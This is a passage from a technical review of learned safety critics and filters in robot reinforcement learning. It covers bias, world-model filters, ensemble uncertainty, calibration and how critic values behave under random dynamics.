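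Omura and colleagues tested the effect by adding zero-mean random noise to the values in their test problem. The critic that used the maximum settled above the optimal values, while the noise hardly affected the critic that followed the current policy. Their method starts training close to the maximum, for speed, and gradually moves to the current policy's value. Combined with a standard algorithm, it raised the average score on ten simulated locomotion tasks from 658 to 746. These scores measure reward, so they do not show how many false successes the method would prevent.

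Much of safe reinforcement learning uses costs instead of safety margins, and the dangerous error there is underestimating the cost. *COP-Q* (2026) reports that a baseline with a single cost critic exceeded its cost limit on three simulated robots, with one, two and four legs, and takes this as a sign that one critic cannot control the bias. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation to their average. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses a filter to keep a robot hand from dropping an object. The filter's critic predicts a distribution of safety values, and the filter uses a pessimistic estimate from that distribution instead of the mean. The designer chooses how far each correction shifts the estimate, and too small a shift still leaves false successes.

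### When the actor falls short of its critic

Robots with continuous controls do need a separate actor. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, measure the actor's shortfall at a state x as

max over actions u of Q(x, u) − Q(x, π(x)),

where π(x) is the actor's action. Training adjusts the actor in whichever direction raises the critic's score, and it can get stuck on a local peak.

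A car heading for a tree might be able to pass it on either side. If there is more room on the left, the critic's scores have a high peak on the left and a lower one on the right, with a dip in the middle. Training will not move an actor that has settled on the right to the better side, because the actor would have to pass through the dip. Jain and colleagues show such an actor on a simulated pendulum with some torques ruled out, and point out that it would perform poorly even with an optimal critic.

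A filter that uses the highest Q-value at a state does not detect this shortfall. It can instead use the Q-value of the fallback policy's action, as the robot-hand filter does. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) removes the actor and structures the critic so that its maximum is easy to find.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a safety policy that could not keep an agent safe where its critic predicted it could. The agent practised reaching goals while the critic decided when the pretrained safety policy should take over. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, all failures occurred after the safety policy had taken over too late to recover. With one safety policy there were no failures in three training runs, and with another there were more than 25.

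### Changes after training

The paper on safe exploration suggests fine-tuning the safety policy while the agent explores. This may improve the policy, but if the critic isn't updated too, it will describe an older version of the policy. Training the critic further can cause the same problem when the policy takes the action with the highest Q, as in Hsu and colleagues' method, because changing the critic can then change the policy.

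*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such a policy changes during training on Atari video games. A single update changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of states. After the score had stopped improving, each update still changed it in about 5 percent. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates it takes to change 10 percent of a policy's actions, and their median answer was 1,000.

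*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how each update during training has side effects on other states, which pass back and forth between the critic and the actor. On Atari, most of these changes evidently didn't lower the score. For a safety critic, they mean that a test of the policy is weak evidence about a version trained even slightly longer.

*LEAP-CBF* (2026) trains a fallback policy and freezes it before making the final estimate of the value that its filter uses. This removes the mismatch between two versions of the policy, but the estimate can still be wrong.

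### The policy as an untrusted oracle

Hsu and colleagues stop relying on the critic's sign rather than correcting its errors. They treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" whose suggestions need checking. To judge a state, they simulate the learned policy from that state and use the outcome in place of the critic's value. A poor policy gives a low rollout value, which is correct for that policy but not necessarily for the best one.

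With this change, the false-success rates for the two Dubins cars drop from 6.6 and 7.9 percent to exactly 0 "by construction". A state now counts as a success only if the policy has reached the target from it in the simulator, and in a simulator without randomness the same policy will reach it again.

The false-failure rates with rollouts were 4.8 percent for the car with the tighter turns and 2.5 percent for the other. Comparing a rollout with itself would give 0 here too, so the team must have compared the rollouts with the exact solution, which it had worked out by geometry for these cars. If so, the learned policy failed from 4.8 and 2.5 percent of the states from which a better policy could have succeeded.

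The method requires an accurate simulator, or at least a known bound on its error. Both margins in the Dubins experiments are distances, so if the real car never strays more than 0.03 from its simulated path, the real outcome can be at most 0.03 worse than the rollout value. A rollout value of 0.05 would then still prove success, but 0.02 would not. Hsu and colleagues expect small simulator errors to leave the false-success rate far below the critic's, but they report no experiment with an inaccurate simulator.

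A filter can run this check before each action, as the section on walking robots explains. Rollouts can also correct the critic in advance. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) uses simulated runs of the learned policy to correct the sign of a learned reach-avoid value.

### A search through 59,049 defences

A rollout of the pursuit game also needs a policy for the defender. Hsu and colleagues took this policy from the same trained network, so a successful rollout shows only that the learned attacker beats the learned defender.

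They tested this by keeping the attacker's policy and searching for a better defence. They divided 50 time steps into ten intervals and let the defender hold one of its three steering commands throughout each interval, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. They based the verdict on the sequence with the worst result for the attacker. If that sequence left the game unfinished, they searched another 50 steps from the state it had reached.

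The search contradicted the rollout in 33 percent of 500 starting states from which the attacker had succeeded, but in only 1.2 percent of those from which it had failed. The learned defender can change its steering at every step, but the defenders in the search had to hold each command for five steps. They therefore missed some narrow captures, which the attacker escaped by an average of 0.02.

The same restriction suggests that 33 percent is an underestimate. Each successful defence the search found is a counterexample in the simulator, but where it found none, a defender that changed its steering more often might still have won. The search could also have missed defences because its second round continued from only one of the unfinished trajectories.

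In one published example, the learned defender chased the attacker directly and lost, while the defender found by search blocked the way to the target and won. The attacker seemed to have time to reach the target first, but an odd turn by the defender led to a combination of positions rarely covered in training, and the attacker responded badly. The search disproves the claim that *this* attacker succeeds from that starting state, but a better attacker might have won, so the state may still belong to the true reach-avoid set.

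The critic's false-success rate of 23.3 percent also came from runs against the learned defender, so it understates the failures that a stronger defender would cause. Only 6.7 percent of the successful starts had a negative critic value. If the 500 states are representative, at least 26.3 percent of all successful starts had a positive critic value and lost to a defence in the search. If half of all starts had failed in the original runs, counting the overturned successes as failures would raise the false-success rate to at least 37 percent.

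A rollout tests a policy only against the opponent, wind or model error simulated in it. A drone that stays safe in simulated still air may crash in a gust. *ISAACS* (2022), a later method from the same laboratory, trains the fallback policy against a second policy that learns to choose the worst disturbance. Both policies may be inaccurate in places, so the run-time check covers all disturbances within a stated range instead of relying on the learned one.

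*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains a fallback policy against a learned opponent for robots that compete in a touchdown game. The training converges to a *local* minimax solution, meaning roughly that neither side can gain by changing its policy slightly. A very different strategy, such as blocking the target instead of chasing the attacker, could still work better.

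## Image-based and high-dimensional critics: states the training data missed

A critic's average error is a poor predictor of how well it will work in a safety filter, because a filtered machine does not visit all states equally often. The critic's classification of states as safe or unsafe changes only at its zero level set, the boundary where its value is zero. An error of half a metre is harmless if a braking car would stop with ten metres to spare, but it can change the classification if only 30 centimetres would remain. The filter does not override the task controller until the machine reaches that boundary, so a machine with a task that pushes it towards the boundary may spend much of its time there.

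Suppose 2 percent of all states lie near the boundary, and the critic misclassifies 40 percent of those and no others. Its error rate over all states is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent. If the filtered machine spends half its time near the boundary, the critic is wrong 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, of the time. At ten control steps a second, that averages two errors every second. The real mix of errors is probably worse, because the filter turns the machine back from states the critic wrongly rejects but lets it continue into states the critic wrongly accepts.

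Training data are often thinnest near failures, because people who record data on a real robot try to avoid these states and a good controller rarely comes close to them. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a data set of this kind for a simulated Dubins car that had to avoid a round obstacle. It combined 1,000 expert trajectories, which never entered the unsafe set, with 50 random ones. Only 1.5 percent of the recorded states were unsafe. That figure includes the 1.1 percent in which the car was already inside the obstacle, which leaves 0.4 percent for the states a critic is meant to find, in which a crash has not happened yet but is unavoidable.

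### Learning safety from camera images

The problem is worst for critics that work from camera images, because many of their tasks have neither a simulator nor a formula for the safety margin. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nobody has a usable model of how the bag bends, and the Skittles inside it are hidden from the cameras.

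The method first trains a *world model*. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on images that people labelled as safe or failed then supplies the safety margin. The critic and the fallback policy learn from trajectories that the world model predicts, using the discounted safety equation, without further contact with the real bag. The latent state has 544 numbers for a simulated car and 98,304 for the bag.

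Each of these parts can be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even an exact solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

The method works well with good data. For a Dubins car with 2,000 random training trajectories, the critic was compared with an exact grid solution. The image-based critic wrongly accepted 0.3 percent of all states as safe and wrongly rejected 2.1 percent as unsafe. A critic that received the car's true position and dynamics wrongly accepted 1.1 percent and wrongly rejected 0.8 percent. Starting from 250 states where the exact controller could keep the car safe, the image-based fallback policy succeeded in 240 cases and the policy with the true position and dynamics in 246.

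For the bag, the team recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random actions, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills. A task policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, a single Skittle fell out. The filter intervened whenever the critic's value fell to 0.3 or below, so it did not rely on the value's sign alone.

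The same filter also worked with Skittles bags in new colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the classic bag, the filter started to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder captured the similarity between the bags, but the dynamics network had learned how only one kind of bag moves. A familiar-looking image is therefore no evidence that the predictions made from it are accurate. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to a larger machine, a Unitree G1 humanoid that must avoid obstacles using a camera, a laser scanner or both.

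### Predicted escapes from unseen failures

Gaps in the training data can make a critic either too permissive or too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model only on driving straight and turning left, the critic classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

If failures are missing from the data, the error is more dangerous. Seo and colleagues added a forbidden region to a Dubins car's environment that the training trajectories never entered, then used the world model to predict what would happen if the car drove into it. In the prediction, the car jumped out of the region to a safe position, because the dynamics network had learned to produce only familiar scenes. A critic trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is safe.

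A critic trained on the data set with 50 random trajectories had a milder version of the same problem, accepting 30 percent of the unsafe states. Its fallback policy still kept the car safe from 98 percent of about 10,000 safe starting states, but from only 63 percent of 181 safe starting states in which the car pointed towards the obstacle.

### Choosing where training starts

One remedy is to start more training episodes near the current boundary, which makes the critic more accurate where small errors change whether it classifies a state as safe. After some training, the engineer samples states with values close to zero, starts new episodes there and retrains the critic. Retraining moves the boundary, so the engineer repeats the process. If half the episodes start in the 2 percent of states near the boundary, those states receive 25 times as many starts as under even sampling.

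However, this procedure uses the critic's own values to find the boundary. If the critic rates states in front of an obstacle as clearly safe when its data never included them, the procedure places the boundary and the new episodes somewhere else. World models further restrict which states the critic trains on. Seo and colleagues started each predicted trajectory from a recorded observation and stopped it after 20 to 30 steps, so their critics trained only on states within that many steps of the recordings. For a robot running at 15 steps a second, 30 steps is two seconds.

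Another remedy is to search for starting states, or for conditions such as road grip, that make the current policy fail. A naive search would pick impossible cases, such as a very high speed in an extreme snowstorm. Every policy would crash in these cases, so training on them would not improve the policy. The search should stay within the cases that some policy could survive, but that set is what the engineer is trying to find.

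Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the set of survivable starts during training. They use the fact that, in a system without randomness, one safe run shows that a start is survivable, while a crash may only mean that the policy is still poor. Some training episodes begin from the ordinary distribution, some from starts that an earlier policy survived but the current one handles badly, and the rest from starts that a classifier does not yet count as survivable. Each new success enlarges the known set and helps train the classifier.

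For a simulated hopping robot, this method devoted a third of its samples to a small gap between two platforms, where the robot needs a special recovery move. The robot learned to stay safe there with this method but not with a comparison method. Across the simulated tasks, So and colleagues report over 50 percent more coverage of difficult starts than the best existing method. Their method also had the highest safety rates on a lunar lander controlled from images. They trained policies rather than reachability critics, but one could train a critic on the same starts.

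The search cannot show that no dangerous starts remain, because it varies only the conditions the designer listed and picks the worst case from a sampled batch with the help of another network. According to So and colleagues, their convergence guarantees may not hold with these approximations. Their scores also count a start as survivable only if at least one tested method survived it, so starts where every method failed do not lower any score. Ruling out failures throughout a region requires a solver that covers the whole region, as in the later braking example.

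### Networks that disagree

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, so disagreement can indicate that a state is unfamiliar.

Seo and colleagues trained ensembles of five or ten networks to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs a probability distribution, and their disagreement, u, is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, u is zero, so u reflects gaps in what the networks have learned rather than randomness they agree on.

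Their filter treats a step with too much disagreement as a failure. If ℓ is the margin from the image classifier and ε the largest disagreement allowed, the new margin is

min{ ℓ, κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The safety Bellman backup then carries this penalty back to earlier states. The critic learns to reject states from which the machine cannot avoid unfamiliar territory, and the fallback policy learns to steer away from it.

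The ensemble's disagreement has to be measured on the step, meaning a state together with an action, because the state predicted after an impossible jump looks normal. Seo and colleagues tested this on a car whose training data contained no failures. The critic trained with a detector that examined only latent states accepted 44 percent of the unsafe states, while the critic trained with the ensemble accepted 5 percent.

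They also compared filters with and without the ensemble on several other tasks. In the block task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. In the Jenga task, a real arm replayed 50 recordings that had all ended with the tower collapsing.

| Test | No filter | Filter without ensemble | Filter with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: unsafe states accepted | – | 30% | 5% |
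| Car: failures from about 10,000 safe starts | – | 2% | 3% |
| Car: failures from 181 safe starts facing the obstacle | – | 37% | 18% |
| Blocks: failures | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Blocks of varied size, weight and friction: failures | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Standard blocks, imitation-learned task policy: failures | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Jenga: failures | 100% | 82% | 8% |

Without the ensemble, the car did slightly better over all safe starts but failed twice as often in the starts that faced the obstacle. With the imitation-learned policy, the filter without an ensemble did worse than no filter.

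The extra safety came with more interventions and more unfinished attempts. In the standard block task, the share of actions that the filter overrode rose from 7 to 38 percent, and the share of unfinished attempts rose from 1 to 8 percent. With the imitation-learned policy, 28 percent of attempts remained unfinished. The advantage depends on incomplete data. When Seo and colleagues gave the car 500 random trajectories instead of 50, the critics with and without the ensemble were equally accurate.

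### Penalising unfamiliar actions directly

A simpler approach lowers the critic's safety values for actions that are rare in the data, without measuring disagreement. Seo and colleagues tried two methods of this kind on the block task. One failed in 33 percent of runs. The other failed in 41 percent, the same rate as with no filter, even though it overrode 55 percent of the actions. Seo and colleagues explain that after lowering the values, zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

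*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty more selectively. Its critic predicts the total future cost of safety violations rather than the worst margin, and training raises the critic's estimates mainly where they are uncertain and already high. Training then picks the most uncertain state-action pairs and fills in their costs from the nearest pairs with confident predictions. In a simulated driving task, the average cost was 5.65 with a standard safety critic, 5.44 with the new method minus the filling-in step, and 5.05 with the full method.

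The headline result, about 40 percent fewer violations, is relative to an agent with no safety constraint. In that task, Bethell and colleagues' critic had an average cost of 6.01, slightly above the standard safety critic's 5.96. Filling in from neighbours also assumes danger varies smoothly. If the floor has a hole between two places where a robot has driven safely, this step gives the hole a low cost.

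### What calibration can and cannot add

The threshold for ensemble disagreement can be set by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses recordings kept out of training. For the Jenga robot, Seo and colleagues used 30 such recordings. For each recording, they found the level that disagreement stayed below in 90 percent of the steps, and they took the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the threshold. For a new recording from the same source, there is at least a 90 percent chance that disagreement stays within the threshold in at least 90 percent of the steps. This guarantee holds however good or bad the networks are.

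Calibration affects how many unsafe states the critic accepts. For the car without recorded failures, raising the threshold 0.3 above its calibrated value increased the share of unsafe states accepted from 5 to 56 percent.

The guarantee limits only false alarms on familiar data, not how many unfamiliar states the ensemble misses. Ten identical networks would satisfy it without detecting any unfamiliar states, because their disagreement would always be zero and would never exceed the calibrated threshold, which would also be zero. To calibrate the detection rate, an engineer would need a representative sample of the states that the data missed. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only this component, not the safety of the whole filter.

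In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) produced a case in which the networks in an ensemble agreed on a wrong prediction. They trained a car's world model on ordinary roads, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The images and steering commands looked familiar, so every network predicted the ordinary speed. Their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

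Another existing filter failed in the same test. It becomes more cautious when the critic's value exceeds the result of one backup. This excess is a one-sided version of the Bellman residual. The critic had learned from the same faulty world model that supplied the backup, so the two were consistent and the filter did not become more cautious.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from the next camera image. Recent prediction errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest critic value it finds within that radius. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. On a real arm that threw a tomato into a bin, with camera images arriving two thirds of a second late, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. In a simulated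 shelf task with similar disruptions, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled.

This method also has a guarantee, but it covers little with the settings used. For the tomato task, with at least 75 percent probability, the fraction of steps in which the prediction error exceeds the radius is at most 0.45 plus 17 divided by the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, that limit is 62 percent. Even when the prediction error is within the radius, the critic's value can be wrong, and the filter can react only after an error has appeared. Cao and Bansal state that the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

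Both calibrations assume that new trajectories are *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning roughly that they could have come from the same source in any order. Cao and Bansal point out that a safety filter can break this assumption, because when it intervenes, the robot makes recovery movements, which may be absent from the calibration recordings.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) builds the caution into training instead. A second network is trained to choose the worst next state from a calibrated set of plausible predictions, and the critic learns whether the system can stay safe despite those choices. This reduced the share of unsafe states that the critic rated safe from 13 to 4.6 percent for a car whose steering sometimes reversed, and from 34 to 6.6 percent for a car that unpredictable pushes could move off course.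 On a real robot arm, failures fell from 44 to 13 percent. The calibrated set covers every step of a comparable new trajectory with a chosen probability, which was 99 percent for the cars. That guarantee does not extend to the critic, because training penalises the second network for leaving the set but does not ensure that it stays inside or finds the worst case there.

### Safe and unsafe states that look the same

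All these remedies depend on the latent state containing the information that determines whether the machine is safe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calls this a central assumption of the approach. This assumption can easily fail, for example when two boxes look identical on camera but one is too heavy for the arm to stop in time.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures the effect by dividing the latent space into cells. With the latent state of an ordinary world model, 96 to 97 percent of safe transitions fell into a cell that also contained a hazard, compared with 44 to 46 percent with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. A filter that must rarely accept a hazard has to reject most of these mixed cells, along with the safe actions in them. When both filters accepted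 the same share of hazards, the one with the separate encoder rejected about half as many safe actions.

If the encoder maps two states to the same latent state, the critic receives the same input for both and must give them the same value, even with more training episodes or a larger ensemble. The engineer has to change the encoder or, if the images are identical, add a sensor that can distinguish the states.

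## Random dynamics: what the critic's sign means when outcomes are uncertain

If a critic's input does not distinguish a heavy box from a light one, the result of lifting the box is effectively random. Wind, wheel slip and motor noise make results random even for a critic that receives the full state, because the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. A critic trained on such transitions learns an average over the outcomes, and the sign of that average does not show whether a failure is possible or how likely it is.

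### A 49 percent crash risk that counts as safe

Suppose a machine is in a state with a margin of 1. With probability p, its next step leads to a permanent crash with a margin of −1. Otherwise it leads to permanent safety with a margin of 1. No action changes these odds. The average value of the next state is 1 − 2p, so the discounted safety equation gives

V = (1−γ) · 1 + γ(1 − 2p) = 1 − 2γp.

For γ near 1, this is about 1 − 2p, which is positive for any crash risk below 50 percent.

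Training on samples leads to the same number. With p = 0.49 and γ = 0.99, the training target is −0.98 for 49 of every 100 transitions and 1 for the other 51. The mean of these targets, about +0.03, minimises the average squared error. A machine that crashes 49% of the time therefore gets a positive value even when the network minimises its loss exactly.

The crash risk that counts as safe depends on how negative the designer makes the margin at a crash. If that margin is −b, the average next value is 1 − (1+b)p, and for γ near 1 the critic's sign changes at p = 1/(1+b). The critic's value therefore stays positive for crash risks up to about 91 percent when b = 0.1, and up to 1 percent when b = 99. In a deterministic system, both values of b would give the same safe set, so a designer may choose the crash margin for convenience without noticing that it sets a risk tolerance when outcomes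 are random.

### A small risk at every step

Now suppose the machine has a 1 percent chance of a permanent crash at every step and otherwise stays in the same state. It is certain to crash eventually. At ten control steps a second, the crash happens after ten seconds on average, and about one machine in 400 survives a minute.

With crash probability p per step, the value satisfies

V = (1−γ) + γ[(1−p)V − p], so V = (1 − γ − γp) / (1 − γ + γp).

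For p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.0001/0.0199, or about +0.005.

The positive sign makes sense if 1 − γ is the probability that the episode ends at each step, as interpreted earlier. The chance of a crash before the episode ends is then 49.7 percent, and the value is 1 minus twice that chance, which is just above zero. The critic's sign indicates whether the chance of a crash within a random period, about 100 steps on average, is below 50 percent.

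Raising γ to 0.999 lengthens this period and lowers the value to −0.82. But the value is still positive when the crash risk is 0.1 percent per step, which adds up to 45 percent over a minute. For any γ below 1, the value is positive whenever the crash risk per step, p, is below (1−γ)/γ, even though the machine is certain to crash eventually. A mild crash margin raises this limit. With γ = 0.99 and a crash margin of −0.1, the value is still positive when the machine has a 10 percent chance of crashing at each step.

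### Averaging before or after the minimum

In both examples the present margin is at least as high as every later value, so the minimum in the safety equation never changes the result. When the present margin is lower than some later value, the result can depend on whether the averaging happens before or after the minimum.

Suppose the present margin is 0.2 and two next states are equally likely, with values of 1 and −0.4. Ignoring the discount, averaging the next values first gives 0.3, and the minimum of 0.2 and 0.3 is +0.2. Taking the minimum first gives 0.2 for the good outcome and −0.4 for the bad one, which average to −0.1. The two calculations give opposite signs, although the crash risk is 50 percent in both.

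Averaging before taking the minimum lets the good outcome's value of 1 offset the crash, even though the worst margin on the good trajectory can't be higher than the present 0.2. Because the minimum is a concave function, Jensen's inequality implies that averaging after taking the minimum never gives a higher result than averaging before.

Ordinary sample-based training takes the minimum first and averages afterwards. Each recorded transition contains one next state, so the program computes the minimum for that state, and the squared loss then averages the resulting targets. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses an equation of the same form, with a maximum in place of the minimum, to seek the highest reward in an episode. Rao and colleagues write the safety equation with the average inside the minimum. Learning that version from single transitions would require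 a network that estimates the average next value, with the minimum then applied to the network's output.

Over several steps, averaging after taking the minimum still does not give the expected worst margin, because the next state's value is already an average when the minimum is taken. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives a small example that uses the highest reward instead of the worst margin. Two policies both earn 6 on the first step. On the second, one earns 12 or 0 with equal probability, and the other earns 9 or 7. The expected highest reward is 9 for the first policy and 8 for the second. The step-by-step equation averages the second reward before taking the maximum, so it rates the policies 6 and 8 and reverses their order.

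If the numbers measure damage instead, the first policy causes more expected worst-case damage, 9 against 8, but under the equation it comes out as less harmful. In general, the learned value is at least as high as the expected worst margin, so any such error makes a policy look safer than it is.

Veviurko and colleagues correct it by giving the network an extra input, the highest reward so far. They prove that the resulting backup is a contraction whose solution is the expected highest discounted reward. A safety critic would need the worst margin so far as its extra input. Its output would then be the expected worst margin, which can still be positive when the crash risk is large.

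They also note that the 2019 safety equation, the 2021 reach-avoid equation and a later constrained version apply only to deterministic environments and policies. Ganai and colleagues also present the reachability update under deterministic dynamics in their 2024 survey.

### From a yes-or-no set to a likelihood

The constrained version is the work of Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A policy trained only for safety always takes the safest action, even when the machine is far from danger. Their method instead trains one policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its own safety value non-negative. For any fixed policy, that value satisfies

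V(x) = min{ g(x), V(x′) },

where x′ is the state to which the policy leads. From states where no policy can stay safe, the method gives up on reward and only tries to limit the worst violation.

A second network outputs a penalty weight for each state, and training raises the weight where the policy violates the constraint. In states where no policy can satisfy the constraint, the weight would grow without limit, so the method caps it. Yu and colleagues prove that training converges to a local optimum. If the starting states cover the whole safe set, any policy that meets all the constraints stays safe when it starts from any state in that set.

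All of this assumes that each state and action lead to only one next state and that the policy chooses a single action in each state. They call deterministic dynamics "a reasonable assumption in safe control problems". With random transitions, x′ can be any of several states, and the constraint on V becomes a constraint on an average like the ones above. In the first example, a policy could satisfy that constraint and still crash 49 percent of the time.

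Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the worst margin with the probability that the policy ever enters the failure set. Call it φ(x). It satisfies

φ(x) = max{ 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise, average of φ(x′) }.

The order of averaging doesn't matter, because the maximum is 1 if x is already a failure, whatever happens next, and otherwise it is the probability of a future failure. Single transitions therefore give the right average, and the resulting probability has the same meaning whatever margin the designer would have assigned to a crash.

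Like the original safety equation, this one needs a discount to rule out false solutions, so the training rule multiplies the future term by γ. The exact solution is then the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until the first failure and trajectories that never fail contribute 0. This average is lower than the true probability of failure. In the second example, it is 49.7 percent even though a crash is certain.

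If the margin is 1 before a permanent crash and −1 afterwards, the original critic's discounted safety value is exactly 1 − 2φ, where φ is the discounted likelihood of a crash. The two critics then contain the same information, and a positive safety value means a discounted likelihood below 50 percent. The advantage of φ is that a user can set a stricter limit than 50 percent and know what it means.

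The 2023 method uses φ to weight the training objective. At a state with an estimated likelihood of 0.3, reward (with a penalty for violations) gets a weight of 70 percent, and reducing violations gets the other 30 percent. The method also measures violations by their discounted sum instead of by the worst one. Limiting only the worst violation allows any number of smaller ones. In a test with a double integrator that started outside the safe set, the 2023 method brought the system back into the set, and the 2022 method never did.

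### What the experiments and the theorem support

Ganai and colleagues compared their method with eight others on six simulated tasks. In one, a drone had to fly in a circle between two boundaries, with 5 percent Gaussian noise added to every transition. Each method trained for nine million steps with five random seeds. Their method usually earned the highest reward among the safety methods. It had no violations with a running half-cheetah and almost none with the drone or with a rolling ball that had to obey a speed limit. In a task with buttons to press and moving obstacles to avoid, the 2022 method earned slightly more reward but had more than three times as many violations.

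The likelihood estimate alone does not explain the improvement. Adding it to the 2022 method while keeping that method's worst-violation value still led to very high violations. The main experiments measured reward and accumulated violations, but did not test whether states with an estimated likelihood of 10 percent led to failure in 10 percent of runs. They support the method for training policies but provide little evidence about how accurate φ is as a warning signal.

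By the convergence theorem, the policy almost surely converges to a local optimum of the weighted objective. The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, a limited number of steps per episode, smooth networks, and the existence of a policy that avoids violations from every start where the safest policy avoids them. The proof also assumes networks large enough to reach the best possible fit.

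The theorem also requires four learning rates that shrink at different speeds. The critics must learn fastest, followed by the policy, the likelihood network and the penalty weight, and the ratio of each rate to the one before it must approach zero. In the experiments, the rates were in the required order, starting at 0.001, 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00005, but they all fell linearly to zero, so their ratios stayed constant and the runs did not meet the theorem's conditions. The order still mattered, because making the likelihood network learn much faster or slower reduced the reward. Even if the conditions had been met, a local optimum of the objective would not limit the failure probability at any particular state.

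*Safe Score Matching*, from September 2026, still assumes deterministic dynamics but allows a random policy. It argues that the system stays in the safe set if every action the policy might choose is safe. It adds that the learned version only approximates this condition and is not a guarantee by itself.

### The unified operator of 2026

Rao and colleagues allow both random transitions and an adversary that chooses disturbances, and they claim more than a likelihood. They combine the task and safety in a single value. Leaving out the choice of actions and disturbances, the equation is

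Q = (1−γ) min{ r, g } + γ min{ r + average next Q, safety value },

where r is the task reward and the safety value is that of the policy currently in training. The second minimum caps the credit for future task reward at the policy's own safety value. An action that leads to a failure should therefore get a negative Q, however much reward it promises. The safety critic learns quickly and the combined critic slowly, so that the cap keeps up with the changing policy.

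For finite problems, training that starts close enough to a safe configuration provably preserves it, and the resulting policy stays in the safe set with probability 1 against every disturbance. This guarantee is much stronger than an average can provide because it assumes that the safety critic is already negative, by a fixed amount, for every action that has *any* chance of leaving the safe set under some disturbance.

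The first example violates that assumption. With margins of 1 and −1, a risky action that leads to a permanent crash with probability 1 percent has a safety value of 1 − 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about +0.98. Only actions with a crash risk above about 50 percent get a negative value. The assumption is plausible when the state, action and disturbance together determine the next state, because the adversary can then choose the bad outcome. Even then, it excludes crashes so far ahead that discounting makes the value positive.

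The theory requires multiplying all margins by a large factor K, which keeps the cap from reducing the task reward in safe states and leaves the margins' signs unchanged. With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 per step and a lowest safety value of 0.1 in the safe set, a factor of 1,010 is enough. In practice, Rao and colleagues tune K by hand because large values can make training unstable.

The proof also assumes that the sampled targets are correct on average. Targets computed from single random transitions are not, because the equation averages over outcomes before taking the minimum, while sampling takes the minimum for each transition before averaging. This error at least lowers the targets on average, so it makes the critic more cautious.

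In experiments on eleven simulated tasks with a learned adversary, the method's average cost per run was at most 0.03. An ordinary safety filter had average costs of up to 0.35 and earned less reward on ten of the tasks. Each figure comes from 1,500 test runs. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks break the strict invariance in their theory, so the theorem does not guarantee these results.

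### Three possible outputs

A designer who expects random outcomes has to decide what the critic's number should mean. The table applies three possible meanings to the two examples, with margins of 1 and −1.

| Output | 49% crash risk on one step | 1% crash risk at every step | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over bounded disturbances | −1 | −1 | A limit on the disturbances |
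| Failure probability over 100 steps | 49% | 63% | The distribution of disturbances and a time limit |
| Expected margin, as learned with γ = 0.99 | +0.03 | +0.005 | The distribution and a meaningful size for every margin |

The worst-case value replaces the average over next states with a minimum over permitted disturbances. Two minimums can be taken in either order, so the ambiguity about averaging disappears. A non-negative exact value means that some policy avoids failure whichever permitted disturbances occur. Learning this value requires a simulator that lets a program choose the disturbance, because a squared loss on randomly disturbed transitions always produces an average.

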